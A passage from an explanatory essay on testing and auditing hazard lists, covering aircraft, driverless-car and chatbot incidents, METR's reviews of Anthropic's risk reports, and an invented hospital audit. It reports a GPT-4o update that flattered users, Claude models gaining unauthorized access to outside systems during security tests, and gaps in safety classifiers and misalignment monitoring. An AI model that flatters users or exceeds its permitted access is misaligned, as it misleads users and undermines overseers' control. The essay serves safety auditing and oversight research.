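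In a functional hazard assessment, an aircraft maker lists the ways each function could go wrong and rates how serious the results would be. Boeing's assessment included unintended activation of MCAS and relied on pilots to recognize and correct the problem. Boeing also examined pilots' responses in a simulator.

But the simulator tests reproduced only the unwanted movement of the aircraft, not the sensor failure that caused it in service or that failure's other effects. On the accident flights, the pilots also faced a shaking control column, which warns of a stall, and alerts about unreliable speed and altitude readings. Dana Schulze, the director of the NTSB's Office of Aviation Safety, said of this combination of alerts, "That's the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019).

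The pilots on the accident flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019) examines those assumptions and the effect of multiple alerts on pilots. The NTSB noted that FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once. Schulze warned that a weakness in the process could affect other aircraft.

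This is the most troubling of the five events for hazard-based adequacy. The basic criterion requires only one test per hazard, so a team could have marked unintended MCAS activation as covered after a pilot corrected it in a simulator test that was genuine but too easy.

The tests were too easy because they created the hazard directly instead of through one of its causes. A cause usually has several effects, and some of them may weaken the safeguard. The same problem could arise in the hospital. A tester who enters an excessive dose by hand can find out whether the dose check blocks it. But if the real cause is a fault in the laboratory system that also triggers a dozen false warnings about other patients, a physician who has just dismissed those may well dismiss the correct one too.

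Entering the dose by hand is still a good test of the software, which behaves the same however many warnings came before, but a poor test of the physician. To test a safeguard that depends on people, the tester should start from each known cause and let all its effects occur. One of the stricter versions of the criterion, which requires covering every loss scenario, encourages teams to test this way.

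Covering the inputs would probably have worked better in this case. A tester could have sorted the sensor's readings into accurate, too high, too low and missing, and tried each at every stage of flight, including a reading that was too high just after take-off. A faithful simulator would then have produced the extra alerts even if the tester had not thought of them. The tests would still have needed typical pilots. Aerospace America reports that the NTSB's recommendations covered both how an average pilot might react and the effect of all possible alerts.

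STPA might also have helped, as most respondents in the FAA's evaluation believed. But a better list alone would not have been enough, because the hazard was already on Boeing's list.

### A known hazard with no test

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began withdrawing it three days later, according to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

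A model's flattery can be dangerous. If a user plans to stop taking a prescribed drug and the model praises the decision instead of explaining the risks, it could contribute to serious harm. In STPA terms, the hazard might be that the model endorses a user's dangerous plan.

OpenAI later said that its staff had discussed the risk of such behaviour "for a while", but nobody had explicitly flagged it for the hands-on testing before release. None of the evaluations used to approve the release tracked the behaviour. The evaluations OpenAI ran generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, in which a small group of users tried the new model.

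More tests of the same kind might have made the update look even better. People often like to hear that they are right, so a test that measures how much users enjoy the answers can reward flattery. Input-space coverage would not have solved the problem either, because OpenAI could have tested prompts on every subject in every language and still approved the update if it had judged the answers by how much people liked them. The tests lacked an oracle, or pass rule, that penalized flattery.

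Some of OpenAI's expert testers did notice that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but such impressions are easy to dismiss when the measured results look good. Goodenough and Gerhart's rule that every test should match a written condition would have been useful here. To follow it, someone would have had to turn the testers' unease into an entry on the hazard list, and OpenAI would then have had to test for it before release.

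Such a test is fairly easy to design. A tester could write 300 plans that each contain a serious flaw and show every plan to the model twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's. The tester would then count the plans where the model points out the flaw in the stranger's version but not in the user's. If the count rose from 15 plans with the old model to 45 with the new one, the difference would be far too large to be due to chance, and the team could investigate before release.

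The test would also need versions that resemble real use. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, so a test that always started with a new user could underestimate the problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, so a team should test the model with the exact system message it will have on release.

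Hazard-based adequacy would have been more likely to prevent this event than any of the other four. The criterion requires a test for every listed hazard, so OpenAI could not have approved the update based on its other results alone. This assumes that someone would have added the risk staff were discussing to the formal list. A company can make that more likely by requiring a written reason whenever it decides not to list a risk that its staff have raised.

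### An interaction at scale

On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic signals across a large part of San Francisco. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. A few days later, Waymo explained in a blog post that its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. However, a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it has made the right choice.

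This arrangement worked at most junctions, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the power cut led to so many requests in a short time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited too long for an answer. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early operations, and said it would adapt them to the fleet's current size.

Dark signals were therefore on the hazard list, and the safeguard worked when few cars needed it. A calculation with invented numbers shows how it can fail as the fleet grows. Suppose each moving car meets a dark signal every five minutes and asks for help at one in five. Ten people are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, so they can answer 20 requests a minute.

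| Cars in the fleet | Requests a minute at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | the car waits about 30 seconds |
| 400 | 16 | most cars wait about 30 seconds |
| 600 | 24 | a queue forms until about 100 cars are standing still for about five minutes each |

The queue stops growing at 600 cars because waiting cars do not make new requests. With 500 cars still moving, requests fall to 20 a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer. In practice the result could be worse, since stationary cars block the road for others.

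Tests with one car and with 400 cars would both pass. Repeating the single-car test 300 times at different junctions would make no difference, because each test assumes that somebody is free to answer. The statistics for passed tests require independent trials, but the cars' delays are not independent in a power cut.

Input-space coverage has the same weakness if the partition describes only what one car can see. It might include dark signals, rain and every shape of junction but omit the number of other cars waiting for help. A hazard analysis has a better chance of finding the problem if the control structure includes the remote staff, since STPA requires the analyst to consider what happens when a command arrives too late. The analyst would also have to draw the whole fleet, because nothing in a diagram of a single car suggests a delay.

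The hospital could run into this problem once it requires a second person to countersign each override. If the laboratory system fails for two hours, all the delayed results will arrive together, and dozens of orders may need a countersignature at the same time. The staff might then approve them without reading them carefully. A tester could check for this by releasing 100 simulated orders within a few minutes, including a few dangerous ones.

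Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre and Waymo's confirmation requests were both meant to make the cars safer. Analysts who list hazards should therefore treat each safeguard as a control action and ask when using it would be dangerous.

### Why accidents cannot give a failure rate

These events show that each kind of gap can occur, but not how often hazard lists fail. Accident records mostly contain systems that have caused harm. They leave out systems with complete lists and systems whose lists have gaps that have not yet led to an accident.

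Suppose companies release 1,000 systems, each with its own hazard list, and five systems cause a serious accident because of a hazard missing from their lists. This could happen if 50 lists had a serious gap and one gap in ten led to an accident, or if 500 lists had a serious gap and one in a hundred led to an accident. The accident records would look the same, although 5 per cent of the lists would be faulty in the first case and 50 per cent in the second.

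The records also omit the successes of hazard-based testing. If a team lists a hazard, finds that the safeguard fails and fixes the safeguard, there is no accident to investigate. These five events therefore don't show that hazard lists usually fail.

A gap in a hazard list rarely causes an accident by itself. In Tempe, an attentive operator would probably have avoided the collision or reduced its severity, and people outside Uber might then never have learned that the design ignored jaywalkers. How often a gap leads to an accident depends on the other safeguards, how people use the system, and luck.

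A single accident is weak evidence of the accident rate, even when the number of trips is known. One fatal crash in 50,000 trips around the Tempe route is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate between 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 2 million. The calculation treats all the trips as alike, although Uber's software and staffing changed over time. Someone who picks a route because a crash happened there will also tend to overestimate its danger.

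Earlier incidents may give no warning of the next one. Before the fatal crash, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car. The Uber car hit a bent bollard in one and a parked car in another, and in the remaining two a passer-by vandalized it. An analyst who relied on these records would have concentrated on rear-end collisions, which accounted for 25 of the 37, and would have found no case of a car hitting a pedestrian.

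Companies can sometimes estimate how often a particular defect will cause harm once they know about it. Cruise spent about three weeks on one such estimate, using past driving data and many simulations, and the result still spanned a factor of ten. The method requires knowing which situation to look for, so it cannot produce a rate for defects that nobody has found.

Early accident reports can also leave out important facts. Koopman recounts that Cruise's reports to the federal road safety regulator one day and ten days after the crash did not mention that the car had dragged the woman. The company included this in its 30-day report. A researcher who used only the early reports would have recorded a collision that another driver had caused, and might have seen no gap in Cruise's hazard list.

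Researchers would also disagree about what counts as a missing hazard. Uber's engineers certainly knew that a car could hit a pedestrian, so a list with just that entry would have been complete in one sense. A more detailed list would have needed separate entries for people who cross away from crosswalks, and perhaps for people who push bicycles. The crash would reveal a missing hazard if the list had to be that detailed, but a poor choice of tests if the general entry was enough. If the engineers had not thought of this kind of crossing, it would be an unknown way of reaching a known hazard under ISO 21448.

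To measure how often hazard lists fail, researchers would need to collect them before release for a large group of systems, including those that never have an accident. They would then match every later incident and near miss against that system's list, using the same level of detail throughout. Shebl and colleagues did something similar for their two hospital teams. Doing this for 50 or 100 AI systems would give a useful estimate, if the companies agreed to deposit their lists with someone who could not change them afterwards.

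## How outsiders can audit a hazard list

Once they have a developer's hazard list, regulators, hospitals and hired auditors can check it in three ways. In a process audit, they check whether the team followed its method. In a content audit, they look for missing hazards. In a link audit, they trace each hazard to a test, a result and a named person who accepted the remaining risk.

A list can pass one audit and fail another. Suppose the hospital's analysts examined every control action in their diagram of the dose assistant and tested every hazard they found. Their list would pass a process audit and a link audit, but it should still fail a content audit because it omits leaks of patient records.

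### Did the team follow the method?

STPA had no formal standard for all industries until March 2025, when the engineering body SAE International published J3307. The standard sets out the steps and documents a team needs before it can call its STPA compliant, so a customer can require compliance in a contract. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit against J3307. A government had paid for a multi-year STPA of an important information system but was not getting the results it expected. The auditors read the team's control structures, hazards and scenarios, interviewed the people involved, and scored 70 items.

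| Score | Items |
|---|---|
| 0 (not addressed) | 57 |
| 1 (partially addressed) | 10 |
| 2 (mostly addressed) | 1 |
| 3 (fully addressed) | 0 |
| Not applicable | 2 |

The team's analysis scored 12 out of a possible 204 points, or about 6 per cent. The team had used STPA's vocabulary without carrying out most of the required activities. Thomas and Young blame the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training and a plan for reviews and quality control, not the engineers, whom they call highly talented.

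The score is a little harsh, since a multi-year project probably began before the standard existed. Some of the zeros may be for evidence that nobody had yet asked the team to keep. But the *STPA Handbook* had described the method itself since 2018.

Thomas also helped to develop STPA, and he and Young recommend more training, facilitators and certification. They say that without the answers the audit gave, sponsors might have concluded that STPA doesn't work. They may be right about this project, but no project can count against a method if good results are credited to the method and bad results are blamed only on the team. It would be more informative to score 20 or 30 projects against J3307 before anyone knew how they had turned out, and then check whether the projects with high scores had missed fewer hazards.

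A score of 100 per cent makes a list worth examining further, but it does not prove that the list is complete. An auditor can confirm that a team examined every control action in its diagram, but the diagram itself may have gaps, as it did at the warfarin clinic. A score of 6 per cent is still a good reason to reject a list.

Process audits take fairly little effort, and a proper analysis need not take years. Thomas and Young report that the US Air Force trained a team and applied STPA in one to two weeks before test flights of an aircraft flown by AI. But an auditor must know which method the developer used, which is one reason Mylius calls for AI companies to publish their methods.

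### Is anything missing?

An auditor can look for missing hazards in at least five ways. The costs below are rough judgements.

| Check | What it needs | Cost | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second independent analysis | analysts who know the system but have not seen the list | days to months of expert time | dangers that neither team would imagine |
| Comparison with incident records | records from this system or similar ones | a few days, once the auditor has the records | dangers that have not yet led to a report |
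| Planted omissions | someone trusted to remove entries from a copy of the list | about a day per reviewer | gaps that are harder to see than the planted ones |
| Publication for comment | a list that is safe to publish | little for the developer | faults that readers cannot see without inside knowledge |
| Counting surprises after release | monitoring, and a rule for matching events to entries | continuing staff time | rare catastrophes |

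A second, independent analysis can find the widest range of gaps, and the overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. The second team should draw its own control structure, or it will repeat any omissions in the developer's diagram. For a small system, this might take a few days.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes close to a second hazard analysis for AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a pilot assessment of how likely AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were to start operating outside the company's control. METR did its own assessment instead of reviewing the companies' assessments, so it would not necessarily repeat their omissions. But the pilot considered only this kind of danger, so it could not show what other dangers the companies had overlooked.

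Incident records are the quickest check, as the missed antibiotic doses showed, but their value depends on how thoroughly someone has searched them. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests meant to have no internet connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company discovered in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, that its search had missed a set containing a fourth incident. METR's request had exposed the gap before METR analysed anything, so an auditor should always ask which records a company searched and which it left out.

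Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but at 95 per cent confidence it is compatible with a scan that detects as few as 47 per cent of such incidents. The scan's designers also knew about all four beforehand.

Planting omissions in a hazard list measures how well reviewers find gaps. Suppose someone removes 20 loss scenarios from a copy of the list, along with every test and safeguard that would reveal them. Reviewers who have never seen the full list notice 15 of the gaps. They also find three real omissions. If real gaps are as easy to notice as planted ones, the reviewers have found about 75 per cent of them, so the list had about 3/0.75 = 4 real omissions and one is still undiscovered.

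With 20 planted gaps, the reviewers' true success rate could be from 51 to 91 per cent, which would put the total number of real gaps between about three and six. The estimate is also probably too low, because someone had already thought of every scenario the auditor removed, and real gaps may be harder to notice. The check is most useful when reviewers do badly. If they notice only 5 of the 20 planted gaps and report no real ones, their report is weak evidence that the list is complete.

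Publishing a list lets people with different knowledge look for gaps, but few may do so, as Shebl and colleagues found when they invited reviewers for the antibiotic lists. A developer can make participation more likely by paying reviewers, including nurses and patients, for each gap they find. It can also publish the short list of hazards and withhold scenarios that would help an attacker.

The remaining check begins after release. UL 4600, a safety standard first published in 2020 for driverless cars and other autonomous products, requires developers to track safety performance indicators. Each indicator compares data with a threshold to test whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For the dose assistant, a claim might be that the dose check stops 99 per cent of excessive orders. The indicator would be the share of excessive orders that pharmacists later find had been approved.

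An indicator can also test the hazard list by counting harmful events and near misses that match no entry. Suppose the hospital records six such surprises in its first 10,000 uses of the assistant, adds them to the list, and records one in the next 10,000. If the rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a fall at least this large about 6 per cent of the time. The list has probably improved, but staff may also have grown tired of reporting. An auditor can check by reviewing a random sample of orders that nobody reported. With the assistant in use, patients are exposed to a missing hazard before it is counted, so the hospital should start counting while the assistant runs in the background.

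### Does every hazard lead to a test?

A link audit takes the least expertise. The auditor picks a hazard and asks for its loss scenarios, the safeguard for each scenario, the tests of that safeguard, their results, and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk. The auditor can also work backward from the tests, since a test that matches no hazard on the list may point to a danger that somebody recognized but never added.

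The auditor can check a random sample of links instead of following every one. If a list has 320 scenarios and 59 chosen at random all lead to a valid test and a signature, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the links are broken. At 20 minutes per scenario, checking the sample takes about 20 hours.

An auditor has to list every route by which people can reach a model and confirm that the safeguards run on each, because a safeguard can pass every test and still be missing from some routes. For example, Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, a gap that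 Anthropic disclosed. The hazard was well known and the safeguard existed, so an auditor would not have found the gap by searching for missing hazards or by testing the classifiers on other channels.

The signature matters because a passed test rarely reduces the risk to zero, and someone has to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, only the most senior officials can accept the most serious risks. The signature should be an individual's rather than "the project team", because an auditor cannot ask a team why it thought three mistakes in 300 were acceptable.

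Even if every hazard on the list is linked to a test, the list may be missing hazards. Deleting a hazard that has no test would improve the audit result, so the auditor should also ask for earlier drafts of the list.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The closest example for advanced AI is METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In the risk reports, Anthropic describes a few catastrophic threats and argues that its models are unlikely to cause them. A reviewer can check these reports for missing threats just as they would check a hazard list, although the reports are not hazard lists in the STPA sense.

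*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, models pursuing aims their developers did not intend posed a low risk of catastrophe. The METR researchers saw only the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

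Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have had too much confidence in the monitoring. Reviewers who see confidential evidence should always say whether it made them more or less confident, even if they cannot describe the evidence.

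METR's review of one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was not a full search for missing threats and could not show whether the whole report omits one. The *Risk Report* claims that its "threat modeling is sufficient", which is in effect a claim that the list is complete, and spends about two pages on this in a section of more than 60. METR's main conclusions were about how well Anthropic could detect misalignment, which is closer to a question about tests than about the list.

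METR found a missing threat in an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up AI research before it can do all of it. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed after considering later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

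METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* separately assesses whether the information was adequate, whether the reasoning was rigorous and whether METR agreed with the conclusion. Auditors of hazard lists could do the same, because a single verdict would not show, for example, that a hospital's dose assistant may be safe even though its hazard list is poor.

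METR had much more access for its next review of the same topic, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic supplied a private version of its August report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

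The public could check less of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the wider study behind the review, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to say so. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see how much they are taking on trust.

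In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that verifying companies' claims is not enough. She writes that no company's public safety claims adequately cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She wants outside investigators to form their own hypotheses and publish as much evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge the investigators. This is a strong argument for content audits in particular, because an auditor who only verifies a company's claims will miss any threat the company has made no claim about.

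### What the EU and US ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has unusually detailed provisions on identifying risks. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. Signatories must assess four named risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
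- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

Developers must also look for other large-scale risks, using what they know about the model, similar models and past incidents, and then write scenarios for each one they find. They cannot remove the four named risks from their lists, which partly solves the problem of short lists being easier to satisfy. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report describing how they identified risks, which gives officials the material for a process audit.

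The code requires independent outside evaluators to test the model for these risks, unless the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. It does not require an independent search for risks that the developer missed. The code concerns harm on a very large scale, so it would not require anyone to list an overdose at one hospital.

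Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A company could fulfil such a pledge by hiring an auditor only to check whether it follows its own procedures. To look for missing hazards too, the auditor would need a contract that allows a separate analysis.

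### Obstacles to an honest audit

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. In the same update, Anthropic explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. But the company also decides which information qualifies. In 2025, Anthropic sensibly asked METR to judge whether the redactions in its pilot risk report were appropriate. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without the redactions to compare.

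The terms of publication matter as much as access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. But a company that has given up its veto can still redact most of the best evidence, as the November assessment showed.

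Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the firm they audit pays them. Good experimental evidence of this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

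Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in a company and not depend on it financially. A speaker in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* said that METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic when it reviewed the 2025 report. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that financial ties are only part of the problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges points out that rules for financial auditors would treat some such ties as conflicts of interest. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes.

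The first objection applies directly to content audits, because people who share friends and an office with developers may also share their assumptions. Even honest people can miss the same hazard, as two groups of pharmacists did when both forgot needle injuries. An audit team should include at least one person from outside the developer's field, and someone other than the developer's managers should choose its members. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could do this. It can already request an outside review of a risk report, though Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

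Developers also have little reason to tell anyone about newly found hazards. The aviation experts in the FAA's evaluation of STPA described "little or no incentive" for companies to share safety concerns from new methods with regulators that have no clear policy on those methods. Thomas and Van Houdt report that companies fear disclosure will lengthen certification and draw attention to concerns that would otherwise escape scrutiny. These are the views of regulators and other public bodies, not the results of a survey of companies. Still, a manufacturer that found and reported five extra hazards would have five more safeguards to test and defend than a competitor that hadn't looked for them.

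Requiring the same analysis from everyone would remove that disadvantage. Aviation has not yet agreed even to a weaker measure, a document describing how aircraft makers could use STPA alongside the usual safety assessments. Thomas reports in *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* that when an SAE committee voted on the document, 48 of the 80 votes were in favour, 12 short of the 75 per cent needed. All the opponents proposed wording that they would accept, so a later version may pass.

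Regulators could also protect companies that come forward. The FAA generally does not fine an airline that promptly reports its own violation and fixes the cause. Under a similar rule for hazards, regulators could agree not to penalize a company for adding an entry to its list, but to penalize it heavily if an accident shows that it knew of a hazard and left it off. The penalty for omission is essential because without it a company could stay silent and lose nothing.

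### An audit of the dose assistant

Suppose the hospital has fixed the dose check, added a countersignature for overrides and passed all 1,800 test cases. Before it extends the assistant to every ward, a regional health authority sends two auditors, a safety engineer and a pharmacist from another hospital. The findings and figures below are invented. The auditors ask for:

- the control structure, with its date and the names of the people who drew it
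- every draft of the losses and hazards, with reasons for any deletions
- the unsafe control actions, loss scenarios and fault tree
- all test records, including failures, with the model version used in each
- three years of medication incidents, near misses and pharmacists' corrections
- the vendor's contract and its record of changes to the model
- the signed acceptance of each remaining risk.

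The auditors spend two days on the wards and draw their own control structure before opening the hospital's analysis, so that the hospital's diagram cannot influence them. Their diagram includes the vendor and the family doctor who continues a prescription after the patient goes home, both of which are missing from the hospital's. The hospital's analysts had examined every control action they had drawn, so their process was sound apart from where they set the system's boundary.

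The auditors list four hazards. Two of them, the overdose and the missing urgent drug, are already on the hospital's list. The other two are new: the assistant could reveal one patient's details in an answer about another, and a patient could keep taking a short-term drug for months because nobody told the family doctor to stop it. An early draft of the hospital's list included the leak of patient details, but someone deleted it with the note "covered by information security". The security team's own list covers only stolen passwords and databases.

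Next, the pharmacist compares 120 incident reports with the hospital's scenarios. Nine of the reports (7.5 per cent) match none of the scenarios, though the true share could be from about 4 to 14 per cent. Five of the nine are missed doses, and four are mix-ups between drugs with similar names. Most of the 120 reports predate the assistant, so they show how orders went wrong without it and are little help in finding dangers it has introduced.

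The engineer removes 10 of the hospital's 40 scenarios from a copy of the list and sends the copy to three pharmacists elsewhere. Together, they notice six of the 10 planted gaps and three real ones. This 60% detection rate suggests that there are five real gaps, two of them still undiscovered, but with so few planted gaps the total could be as high as 11. The auditors decide to repeat the exercise with nurses, who see different mistakes.

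The links are the weakest part. All 1,800 test cases are for the overdose hazard, and the missing-drug hazard has none because the analyst added it late. The vendor replaced the model three weeks after the tests. The emergency department enters its orders on a separate screen, where the dose check does not run. The acceptance form for the remaining risk names a committee.

| Finding | What the hospital must do before extending the assistant |
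|---|---|
| The diagram omits the vendor and family doctors | redraw it and examine their control actions |
| Two hazards are missing | add them, with scenarios, safeguards and tests |
| Nine incidents match no scenario | write scenarios for missed doses and similar drug names |
| The missing-drug hazard has no tests | test it in a varied set of 300 cases |
| The vendor has replaced the model | repeat the 600 cases that depend on the assistant's answers |
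| The emergency department has no dose check | install it there, or keep the assistant out of that department |
| No individual has accepted the remaining risk | have the medical director sign, or refuse to |

The emergency department cannot wait for the rest, so the auditors ask the hospital to switch off the assistant there the same day. The basic hazard-based criterion already required the hospital to keep testing, because one of its two listed hazards had no test. Running that test would not have fixed the other problems.

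The audit takes about 15 working days of the auditors' time, plus a few hours from each outside pharmacist. The auditors report that they found two missing hazards and probably did not find every missing scenario. They also require another audit after a new model, a new route for entering orders, or two harmful events in a year that match nothing on the list. The hospital must report each such event to the auditors within a week, and the vendor must give notice before it changes the model.
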